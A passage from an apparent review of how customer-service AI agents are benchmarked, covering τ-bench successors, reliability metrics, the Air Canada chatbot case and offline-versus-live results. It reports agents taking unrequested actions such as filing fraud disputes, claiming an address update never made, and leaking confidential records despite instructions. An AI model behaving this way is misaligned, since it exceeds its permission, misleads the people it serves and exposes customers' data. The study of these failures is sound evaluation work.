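The experiment shows a large gain in the practised domains and a small one elsewhere. It doesn't show that leading models score well because of such training, but the telecom results are suggestive. Anthropic's telecom score rose by 26.5 points between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, with the same customer and the same prompt additions, while retail stayed flat. Practice on similar tasks would produce a jump like this, in one domain and three months after its tasks became public. The score could also have jumped because the newer model stopped giving up too early, a habit that a checklist alone might largely correct.

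### What a report has to state

For two scores to be comparable, each report should state at least the following:

- The release of the benchmark, the number of tasks and any corrections or exclusions, with a separate score for each domain.
- The measure (pass^1 or pass^k), the number of trials per task and the standard error.
- The model that played the customer and any change to its prompt.
- The exact version of the agent's model, its provider, the date of the test, the reasoning effort (in tokens if possible) and the sampling settings.
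- The scaffold and the agent's full prompt, including additions to the policy and any worked examples.
- The step limit, and how empty replies, malformed tool calls and server errors count.
- Whether the developer trained the model on these tasks or on simulated tasks in the same domains. Anthropic makes a disclosure of this kind for ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark whose public tasks it used to train Opus 4.6.

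The full conversations should also be available, since the leaked examples came to light only because someone searched the logs.

If two reports differ on any of these points, there is no reliable way to adjust one score to match the other, but rerunning both agents in the same set-up is usually affordable. On Princeton's leaderboard, a run of the 50 airline tasks cost between $0.31 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $180 with Claude Opus 4.1.

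## More realistic tests: company documents, speech and larger business systems

Even an agent that passes nearly every airline task has worked with only one small database, one short rulebook and typed messages from customers. Yao and colleagues kept the simulated business simple so that failures were easy to trace. Six newer benchmarks each add something they left out: a library of company documents, phone calls, a commercial software product, other kinds of business, several services in one conversation, or another language. Most had to simplify something else to keep marking automatic.

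### Rules that the agent has to find

In the retail and airline domains, the agent's prompt contains the whole policy. Shi and colleagues released τ-Knowledge in March 2026. In its banking domain, the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A task requires an average of 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls.

The documents also describe 51 tools that the agent can't see at the start. Their names end in arbitrary digits, as in "get_closure_reason_history_8293", so the agent can hardly guess them. If it doesn't find the right document, it can't use the tool it describes.

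In one of the 97 tasks, a customer called Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank has an internal procedure for this:

1. The agent checks that the account has no open disputes, no replacement card on its way and no unpaid balance. It finds that Nakamura owes 75 dollars and pays this from the checking account, with Nakamura's agreement.
2. It checks whether the bank has already tried to keep this customer within the past year. If so, it should skip the next offer and close the card.
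3. It asks for the reason and records it.
4. Nakamura has had the card for three years, and customers with at least two years qualify for a free year. The agent offers to waive the fee and records the waiver with the right expiry date.

Nakamura's hidden instructions are to accept the waiver but not to ask for it, because the customer doesn't know it exists. An agent that simply closes the card on request fails. The recorded solution uses seven tools that the agent must first find in the documents.

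Other tasks depend on the order of the actions. In one, a customer wants to close two accounts and then open two new ones. At this bank, a closed account disqualifies the customer from business checking, so the agent has to explain why the closures can't come first.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of searching. *Embedding search* turns each text into a list of numbers and returns the documents closest in meaning to the query. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with it. With a terminal, the agent can open and search the documents as files. In a further condition, the researchers gave the agent exactly the documents it needed. The table shows the percentage of trials passed at high reasoning effort:

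| Agent | Documents supplied | Embedding search | Keyword search | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 |

Search was only part of the difficulty, since no agent passed more than 40% of tasks even when given the right documents. GPT-5.2 came last when it was given the documents and first when it had to search, although some of these gaps are small for a test of 97 tasks. It also took about nine times as long as Opus 4.5 when both used the terminal, and scored almost the same. The pass rate doesn't include this delay, which a waiting customer would notice.

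Putting all 698 documents in the prompt worked worse than searching them, with a best score of about 12%. With no documents, agents averaged about 2%, because two tasks test only whether the agent avoids making things up. Agents can apparently pass very few of this domain's tasks by guessing.

Scores have risen quickly. In a later update on Sierra's website, Shi and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of trials and had a pass^4 of 20.6%. They say pass^4 more than doubled from 9.3%, but their paper lists 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with embedding search, so the best pass^4 rose by only about half. The newer runs also let each model combine all the search methods, which may explain some of the gain. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* page ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, higher than any of the March models scored when given the documents.

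Better searching seems to explain part of this progress. GPT-5.5 made about 9 searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, and searched again when the customer said something new. Weaker agents often searched only once, at the start. Some also took the right actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. The end-state check catches these extra actions.

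The documents are more consistent than a real company's. Shi and colleagues first had language models create a table of products, fees and limits, then had them write articles from it. This lets a program confirm, for example, that only one savings account meets a customer's conditions. Because the articles come from the same table, they also agree with one another, apart from deliberate traps such as expired promotions. Employees of a real bank may find two documents that list different fees and have to work out which is current.

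### Customers who call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. Both sides can speak at once, so the customer can interrupt, say "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, or cough. The agent has to decide which of these to respond to.

A language model writes the customer's words and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. The researchers then add traffic noise or a barking dog, compress the sound to telephone quality and drop a few fragments of the audio. The simulated customer and the agent exchange sound in steps of a fifth of a second. Simulated time stops between steps, so a slow but capable model can play the customer without causing pauses in the call.

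The clean condition has American accents and no noise or interruptions, and the realistic condition has all the complications. GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in text. xAI's voice agent passed 51% in clean conditions and 38% in realistic ones, OpenAI's passed 49% and 35%, and Google's passed 31% and 26%.

Most of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 therefore existed before noise was added. GPT-5 can reason for as long as it needs before replying, while the voice agents typically answered in about a second. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, passed 54% on average, close to the best voice agent, but the results varied by domain. In retail and airline, GPT-4.1 scored five points higher than the best voice agent in clean conditions, while in telecom xAI's agent beat it by 58% to 34%. No model was tested in both text and speech, so the results can't isolate the effect of speech.

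Ray and colleagues also added the complications one at a time in retail. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All complications | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Accents sharply reduced the performance of xAI's agent but barely affected Google's. This matters to a company choosing between them, particularly given the dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found with human participants. But the voices were synthetic, and xAI's agent may have had trouble with the voices themselves rather than the accents. The smaller differences are less reliable, since a score from one run of 114 tasks has a standard error of nearly five points. xAI's agent did better with accents, noise and interruptions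 together than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that the complications partly compensate for one another, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

Two raters examined 91 failed calls and found that the main obstacle was identifying the customer. Agents misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out, and then could not open the account. But among tasks that became too hard even in clean speech, faulty reasoning caused more failures than mishearing (13 against 10). In one call, the agent said it had updated an address but had made no tool call.

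The raters blamed the simulated customer for 9 of the 43 failures on tasks that text models had passed but most voice agents failed in clean conditions. They blamed it for 5 of the 48 failures on tasks that most voice agents failed only with the complications. These shares don't apply to all failed calls, because the raters looked only at tasks that most voice agents had failed.

Grading is also less exact for speech than for text. An agent can say $41.64 aloud in several ways, so a language model decides whether the agent gave the customer the required figures. The simulated caller has a perfect memory and more patience than most real callers. The tested agents date from December 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

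### A commercial product with no write actions

Companies use Salesforce's software to track their customers, sales and support cases. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) fills one test installation of this software with 29,101 synthetic records for a company that sells to businesses, and another with 54,569 for a company that sells to consumers. About two-thirds of the professionals who tried the installations, all of whom used Salesforce several times a day, rated them realistic or very realistic.

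The benchmark has 4,280 queries on sales, price quotes and service. In one type of query, the agent has to assign a new support case to an employee. It looks for the person who has closed the most cases of that kind, settles ties by experience with the product, and then picks whoever has the fewest open cases. It replies with the employee's ID, and a program compares this with the correct one.

But the agent's two tools only search the records, and it doesn't assign the case. This keeps the test easy to run in a commercial product because nothing has to be reset between trials. It also leaves out the mistakes that matter most in τ-bench, such as sending a refund to the wrong person or canceling the wrong order.

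Huang and colleagues report that leading agents succeed on about 58% of queries when they get all the information at once and about 35% when they have to ask for it in conversation. The two figures come from different companies' records, so the 23-point gap between them doesn't measure the drop for either company. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell 28 points for the company selling to consumers (from 58.3% to 30.0%) and 19 points for the one selling to businesses (from 54.1% to 35.1%).

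Part of it comes from the unusual setup of the conversational version, where the simulated user holds the routing rules and the agent has to ask for them. In a real company, the agent would more likely get such rules from its employer, as in τ-bench. Still, asking was clearly a weakness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had not obtained all the information it needed in 9 of 20 failed conversations.

The simulated user's instructions also include a worked example that mistakenly changes a question about the employee with the *shortest* handling time into one about the *longest*. If the model playing the user makes the same kind of mistake, the agent can correctly answer the question it was asked and still fail. Huang and colleagues found one simulator error in a sample of 20 conversations, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

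A separate set of 480 queries asks for information the agent should not disclose, such as another customer's phone number or unpublished pricing. With the standard prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have almost no awareness of confidentiality. However, the standard prompt contained no rule about confidentiality, and the models had been told to answer questions from the database.

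The second experiment, which added explicit instructions to decline such requests, is more worrying because most models still answered most of them. In conversations, GPT-4o mini refused 48%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21% and Llama 4 Maverick 2%. The instructions often lowered success on ordinary questions, for example from 26.5% to 22.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Llama 4 Maverick improved. All of these models are at least 18 months old. The comparison is worth repeating on current models because a support agent with access to every customer's records needs to follow this kind of rule.

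### More businesses and longer errands

Thinkingbox, the benchmark on which Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times, covers five businesses. Two of them serve employees who need a laptop, a password or access to a program. The researchers rebuilt the requests from confidential support cases at real organisations, using fictional people and records. Completing a request can require changes in several systems, for example to an approval record, an access list and a support ticket.

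As in τ-bench, a program checks the final database. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right change can still pass if it describes the change wrongly.

The wider range of businesses reveals large differences that a retail score would conceal. The table shows the percentage of trials passed:

| | Retail | Hotel booking | Car insurance | Bank IT support | Consulting IT and HR |
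|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the policy | 945 | 3,684 | 2,471 | 3,392 | 1,747 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7 | 50.0 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6 | 21.1 | 8.3 | 35.7 | 27.8 |
| Average of 14 models | 58.8 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 36.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed about two-thirds of retail trials but only one in twelve in car insurance. The same model scored 91.9% on τ²-bench's retail tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models know standard shop procedures better than those of other businesses. Retail also has by far the shortest policy, which could explain some of its advantage, although insurance was the hardest on average and its policy isn't the longest. The number of actions can't explain the gap between retail and insurance, since their tasks need almost the same number.

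*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Capital One, tests conversations that involve several services at once, such as a flight, a hotel and a restaurant. Its 25 domains consist of 11 services and 14 combinations of them. Details of cities and attractions come from Wikipedia, and most other records are synthetic.

Success fell steeply once a conversation involved four or more services. With eight or eleven services, no model passed any trial. There are only ten such tasks, and the marking rule makes them especially hard. An agent passes only if it makes every tool call in the answer key with the same details and gets identical results. The key includes searches as well as bookings, so an agent that finds the right hotel with a different search can fail. Each added service creates more chances for a harmless difference like this to cause a failure. However, extra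 calls don't count against the agent, so it could book a second, unwanted hotel and still pass.

The ranking suggests that this rule measures something other than good service. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 41.1% of tasks in all three trials. GPT-5.4 completed 21.0%, less than the 28.4% for Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the Gemma models. Yet GPT-5.4 came second on Thinkingbox, and Gemma 4 E2B was one of the two weakest models that Yano and colleagues tested in Japanese. Another Gemma model played the customer in T1-Bench, which may have helped the Gemma agents. An agent that ranks below a much weaker one may just have searched differently.

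### The same tasks in Japanese

Translating a benchmark can make agents fail for reasons that have little to do with their ability. In a machine-translated Japanese version of τ-bench, the database stored names in Latin letters while customers gave theirs in Japanese script, so agents couldn't find the records. For J-tau, released in October 2026, Yano and colleagues translated the text and also replaced the names, addresses, airports and prices. For example, Emma Kim, who flies from New York, became Kimura Tsubasa, who flies from Tokyo. Experts reviewed the translated policies and customer instructions in the retail and airline domains.

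The table shows the percentage of trials passed on tasks whose content needed no repair:

| Model | Airline, English | Airline, Japanese | Retail, English | Retail, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 85.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.9 | 52.8 | 72.1 | 35.4 |
| llm-jp-4.1-8b | 64.2 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 61.3 |

The strongest models lost little or nothing on the Japanese tasks, except for GPT-5.6 Sol in the airline domain. Of the two small models, Qwen3.5-9B beat the Japanese-developed llm-jp-4.1-8b on the English tasks but lost to it by 9 and 26 points on the Japanese ones. A Japanese company that chose between them on English scores would have picked the model that performed worse in Japanese.

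The simulated customer also spoke Japanese and followed its guidelines less closely than in English, which may explain part of the drop. The shop and airline otherwise match the English version, with the same small databases and similar rules.

### What each benchmark adds and leaves out

| | Source of data | Size | Customer | Marking | Main simplification left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Knowledge | Documents that language models wrote from one table of facts | 698 documents, 97 tasks | Language model with if-then rules | Final database | The documents agree with one another |
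| τ-Voice | Three τ²-bench domains | 278 tasks | Language model with a synthetic voice | Final database; a model checks spoken facts | A patient caller with a perfect memory |
| CRMArena-Pro | Synthetic records in Salesforce | 83,670 records, 4,280 queries | Language model that gives details gradually | Correct answer or overlapping words; a model judges refusals | Agents can't change records |
| Thinkingbox | Fictional records based on real support cases | 507 tasks in five businesses | Cooperative language model without tools | Final database; a model checks 30 final messages | One correct outcome per task |
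| T1-Bench | Partly Wikipedia, mostly synthetic | 525 task templates, 76 tools | Language model that requests only what the tools support | Tool calls and results in the answer key | No impossible requests |
| J-tau | τ-bench records with Japanese details | 278 tasks | Language model speaking Japanese | Much as in τ-bench, with empty replies counted as failures | The same small businesses |

These benchmarks all still use a language model as the customer, and none of their papers reports a trial with real customers. They add realism mostly to the business setting and the communication channel.

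### Does realism cost control?

Simulated customers in the telecom domain, who had tools to inspect a simulated phone, made fewer errors than those in retail and airline. This suggests that a richer simulation need not be harder to control, even though it has more parts that can go wrong.

In a second example, from the banking domain, Shi and colleagues wrote conditional rules into the customer's instructions. In one task, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. Such rules let the customer change course mid-conversation, as real customers do, but at a point the task writer has chosen. Two annotators with customer-service experience read 194 conversations and found 4 (about 2%) in which the customer made an error that could have stopped a correct agent from completing the task. The rate in the earlier review of the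 retail and airline domains was 12% to 13%.

The rules may not fully explain the result, because GPT-5.2 played the banking customer, while the older GPT-4.1 played the others. Running GPT-4.1 with the banking rules would separate the effect of the rules from that of the model, but nobody seems to have done it. The result does show that a simulated customer can be reliable when the business has hundreds of documents.

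τ-Voice adds realism while giving researchers more control than recorded calls could. They can repeat the same cough at the same moment for every agent, or remove the noise and keep the accent. The comparison of single complications in retail depended on this control. Ray and colleagues also checked whether stopping the clock affected the agents, and found no harm even from five-second delays.

In J-tau, Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign a cause to each failed retail trial. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, adapting the names and details, along with the task repairs, reduced failures caused by the test from 54 to 4 out of 342 trials, but failures caused by the simulated customer rose from 14 to 36. Some of these customer failures may have been hidden before, because a failed name search could end the conversation before the customer made a mistake. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, failures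 caused by the test fell from 56 to 6, while those caused by the customer rose only from 14 to 16.

Thinkingbox suggests that using the same model to simulate the user doesn't guarantee that every agent faces the same test conditions. GPT-5.4 mini played the user for every agent in the benchmark. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies for claims that the instructions and conversation didn't support. They flagged 6.3% of replies overall, but the share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged replies, so the true rates are probably lower, but false alarms are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some agents may ask for details that the instructions don't contain, which leads the simulated user to invent them.

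An agent's own questions influence how often the simulator goes wrong, which weakens the argument that a shared simulator is fair because every agent faces the same faults. A benchmark could reduce the problem by keeping more of the customer's facts in a program, as the telecom domain does with the phone, or by fixing the customer's response to foreseeable events, as the banking domain does.

Making the tests more realistic clearly added labour and running time. Two people who had not written the banking tasks checked each one and worked through at least one solution by hand. The researchers then reread the agents' conversations to look for unintended shortcuts. Agents using the terminal made an average of 29 calls per task to search the documents. To tell whether an agent that failed a banking trial missed a rule or misapplied it, a developer has to run the task again with the right documents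 supplied.

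## What a success rate omits: harm, robustness, cost and live service

Suppose two agents each pass 90% of their retail trials. When the first agent fails, it tells the customer that it can't help and leaves the order alone. The second refunds the wrong person, which loses the shop money. Their success rates are still the same, because a failed trial counts as zero whatever the agent did.

### Measuring reliability and harm

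In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure such differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks that Princeton kept after removing the doubtful ones, and on GAIA, a set of 165 general research questions. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

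- *Rephrased requests.* GPT-4o rewrote each task's instructions in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- *Tool faults.* Each tool call had a probability of 0.2 of running into a simulated fault, most often a timeout or a server error.
- *Changed formats.* The tools returned the same information in another form. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

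For each change, robustness is the success rate under that change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The agent also rated its confidence in each result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the whole conversation for rule breaches, such as skipped identity checks, unauthorised changes and wrong charges.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task:

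outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here, p is the share of the five runs that pass. A task that passes every time contributes 1, one that passes four times contributes 0.36, and one that passes three times contributes 0.04. Unlike under pass^k, a task that fails every time also contributes 1.

*Calibration* measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its results. The researchers group runs by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. An agent that is always 95% confident but passes 60% of its runs has a calibration of 0.65.

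For rule breaches, the judge rates severity from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the ratings to weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). Each task with a breach counts with its worst one:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity in those tasks)

The first agent in the example above commits no breaches and scores 1. The second commits a high-severity breach in 10% of tasks and scores 0.9. The scores separate the two agents, but 0.9 still looks good for an agent that misdirects one refund in ten. An agent with a minor breach in 40% of tasks would get the same score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

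The formula also weights ratings of 6 to 8 as medium severity, although the judge's instructions describe that range as high severity and give exposed personal data as an example.

### What the study found on the airline tasks

The table shows four of the 13 agents on the dashboard for Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The letters are labels for this comparison.

| Agent | Runs passed | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Free of breaches | Average severity of breaches |
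|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.93 | 98% | 0.50 |
| B | 72.3% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 86% | 0.50 |
| C | 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 92% | 0.70 |
| D | 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 69% | 0.60 |

Agent C passed fewer runs than agent B and broke the rules less often, but its breaches were more serious on average. Agent D had the second-highest outcome consistency of the 13 agents because it failed many of the same tasks every time. Predictable failure is useful if a company can keep those requests away from the agent, but it would be a poor reason to choose agent D.

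Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach for every model. Most would change the database, so the end-state check would usually fail those trials too. The severity score adds a measure of how bad the failures are and covers skipped identity checks, which the end-state check does not detect.

The newest models broke far fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of the remaining breaches as low to moderate in severity. On the dashboard, however, average severity is between 0.50 and 0.75 for all 13 agents, which is medium or worse. The description and the dashboard figures may come from different versions of the analysis, and the averages for the best agents are based on very few breaches.

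Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and a combined measure of confidence, rose moderately on the airline tasks over two years of model releases but barely rose on GAIA. The researchers conclude that reliability is lagging behind accuracy. Some of the lag is due to how the score is calculated, because robustness makes up a third of it and had little room to improve, being already close to its maximum for most models.

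The high tolerance of tool faults is weaker evidence than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so the agent sees an error in roughly one call in 48. The failed call also never runs, so an agent can't issue a second refund by repeating a call that worked but returned an error.

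Rephrasing affected the models more unevenly, and Rabanser and colleagues call it a key differentiator. But most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, and the pronounced drops were on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request leads to much the same few tool calls however the customer words it, while misreading a research question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

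The agents' confidence ratings were a clearer weakness. All the agents were overconfident on the airline tasks, although newer Claude models were somewhat better. For most models, having staff check only the conversations in which the agent was least sure would have worked no better than choosing conversations at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to tell their successes from their failures. The agents also gave their ratings after finishing the task, when a wrong refund would already have gone out.

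These results come from 26 tasks and one scaffold, and could differ with another scaffold. The judge, GPT-4o, is much older than many of the models it assessed, and the researchers list checking the safety measures against human judgments as future work. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 broader criteria, which generally produced higher breach rates, so the rate depends heavily on the judge and its criteria.

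### An expensive answer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. He bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

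The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that the airline wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal member called the second argument "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

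The chatbot didn't change any records, so it could have passed a τ-bench task whose answer key contained no write action. Requiring it to link to the correct policy wouldn't have helped either, because it gave the customer that link. A judge that compared the reply with the policy could have caught the mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as a failure that confidence measures would detect. That seems optimistic, because a calibration test could have exposed the problem only if it included a question about late bereavement claims, and grading the answer to that question would have exposed it anyway.

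The case is weak evidence about current agents, since the chatbot dates from 2022 and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But this kind of harm is still relevant, because many support agents mostly answer questions, and a customer can lose money by acting on a wrong answer long after the conversation ends.

### What a support department tracks

Companies that run support agents measure several things that a benchmark trial can't show. Three of these companies have published results from tests on their own customers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) covers five agents at the bank Nubank. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports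 on Meituan's food-delivery service, Keeta.

| Measure | Why a trial can't show it | Reported change in live service |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | No staff take over, and nobody counts their work | 63.3% to 80.8% (Stoianov and colleagues) |
| Staff time per customer | As above | Down 30.4% (Stoianov and colleagues) |
| Customers who return within 48 hours | The simulation ends with the conversation | 34.1% to 28.9% (Stoianov and colleagues) |
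| Typical time to reply | The simulated customer doesn't mind waiting | Down 27.7% (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Cost per service order | A pass counts the same at any price | Down 70.5% (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Satisfaction, card delivery | Nobody surveys the simulated customer | Up 37 points (Gupta and colleagues) |

T-Tech compared its agent with an older scripted bot, Nubank with earlier versions of its own agent, and Keeta with an agent built on GPT-5.4.

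Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A conversation may close without staff because the problem was solved or because the customer gave up, which is why repeat contacts matter. With the new agent, 28.9% of T-Tech's customers still came back within 48 hours, although this was an improvement.

A satisfaction score can make an agent look better while it does less of the work. Nubank uses the *transactional net promoter score*, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service after an interaction minus the percentage who would discourage others from using it. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise an agent's score by sending difficult or frustrated customers straight to staff, leaving the agent with the easy ones.

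A τ-bench score usually reflects a needless transfer only if the customer's request needed a write action, so these transfers are worth counting separately. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) counted them at Nubank using simulated customers. A model classified 16% to 34% of conversations as ending in an unnecessary transfer, depending on the version.

An agent's use of money, time and similar resources varies between runs of the same task as well as between models. Judging by the resource scores on Princeton's dashboard, an agent's use typically varied by 16% to 26% around its average. A company that handles thousands of conversations can budget for this variation, but it matters more to a customer who gets a slow conversation.

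Some benchmarks have started to include time and effort in their scores. *CirrusBench* (2026) has 1,925 tasks drawn from real cloud-service support tickets and measures both whether the agent's answer is correct and how efficiently it resolves the request. These measures still only approximate customer satisfaction, because the customers who wrote the tickets never interact with the agent.

### Do benchmark scores predict live results?

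No published study appears to compare several agents' τ-bench scores with their results in live customer service. It is therefore unknown whether an agent that scores five points higher on the benchmark would resolve more real requests.

The closest comparison with real users comes from programming. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings of coding agents with changes in the agents' scores on seven benchmarks. The correlation was 0.66 when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and −0.11 when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. With so few benchmarks, chance could explain either figure, so the study mainly shows that we can't assume benchmark scores and user ratings improve together. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their scores predict results on other tasks, instead of by their average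 score. Nobody has the data to do this for customer service yet.

The remaining evidence comes from companies that wrote the offline tests, built the agents and reported the live results. They have good access to real customers, but also an obvious interest in showing that their methods work.

Nubank's results are the most favourable to offline testing. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of the card-delivery agent and found that those that failed less often in offline tests also got higher satisfaction ratings from customers. The two best versions cut the offline failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by up to 37 points.

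But the first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers, while later ones could track a card and order a replacement, so almost any sensible test would rank those versions correctly. The researchers also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so the comparison leaves out agents that did badly offline but might have done well with customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues tested the simulation more directly by comparing four deployed versions of the same agent on simulated and real conversations, using the same automated judges for both. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74, but four versions are too few to rule out chance. Because both sets of scores came from the automated judges, the correlation also doesn't show that the simulation predicts satisfaction.

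Their simulator is a commercial product that plans the customers and keeps the tool results consistent. As a baseline, they also prompted one language model directly to play the customer and had another invent the tool results. In this baseline, the version that did best in real conversations came last. τ-bench also uses a directly prompted language model as the customer, but its tools run on a real database. Real customers also tended to write less than the product's simulated ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of the product's simulated conversations.

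Nubank then used simulation to choose a new card-management agent. The winning version had the lowest rate of needless transfers, and in live service customer satisfaction was 36.69 points higher than with the card-delivery agent it replaced. This shows that the process produced a good agent, but because the live test left out the losing versions, it doesn't show whether the simulation ranked the candidates correctly.

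T-Tech did put several candidates in front of customers. Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned about 19,000 customers to four language-model agents or the old bot for nine days. Three of the agents used the same base model with different training. One learned from examples by GPT-5.5, and two learned from rewards, one of which also favoured answers that matched the company's templates. The offline test consisted of 500 past requests that the old bot had passed to staff. All figures are percentages:

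| Agent | Offline: answers with unsupported or rule-breaking content | Offline: customer's need met | Live: closed without staff | Live: critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 | – |
| Trained on examples | 13.6 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 3.1 |
| Trained on rewards | 8.6 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 0.9 |
| Trained on rewards, with templates | 23.5 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 2.8 |

Neither offline measure correctly ranks the agents by how many conversations they closed without staff. The agent that met customers' needs least often offline came second in live service, less than a point behind GPT-5.5. The template-trained agent beat that second-placed agent in 74.2% of decided offline comparisons of how well their answers matched what human staff would say, but it closed the fewest conversations of the four. The measure of unsupported content was more useful as a warning. The agent that scored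 worst on it also did worst with customers, and the agent that scored best made the fewest critical errors.

The offline test graded only one reply per request, so a full simulated conversation might have predicted more. T-Tech's agent also can't change records, so a benchmark that compares databases could not have counted its critical errors. These were wrong or misleading answers, the kind of harm in the Air Canada case.

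Keeta's test is much closer to τ-bench. It has a simulated customer, a simulated business whose records change only when the agent acts, and a pass mark based partly on the final state. It is also stricter, because an agent fails if it skips a required step or reports an action it never took. Jiang and colleagues used this test while they improved their own model over five rounds of training:

| | After initial training | After five rounds |
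|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Simulated conversations with a confirmed fault | 6.42% | 1.97% |
| Live satisfaction compared with the GPT-5.4 agent | −4.6 points | +1.7 points |

The success rate rose by about one point, while satisfaction rose by more than six points relative to the existing agent. At the end, the GPT-5.4 agent still passed more of the simulated cases, but customers were about equally satisfied with both agents. Jiang and colleagues warn that the test result doesn't extend to satisfaction in live service, and they compare each new version with the existing agent on real customers before releasing it.

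A test on which agents already pass 93% of cases leaves little room for improvement, and the leading τ-bench scores have the same problem. The figure in the second row suggests a partial remedy. It comes from inspecting the same simulated conversations more closely, and it fell by more than two-thirds as satisfaction rose. But the training used faults that a similar inspection had found in live conversations, so part of the drop may mean only that the model learned what the inspectors look for.

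Even when a test correctly predicts how an agent will reply, it may not predict what happens to customers. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a new version of an assistant that offered or announced transfers to staff less often when tested on past conversations. With live users, offers to connect the user to a person also fell, from 9.56% to 2.49% of replies. But the share of users who reached a person hardly changed, at 8.56% before and 8.20% after.

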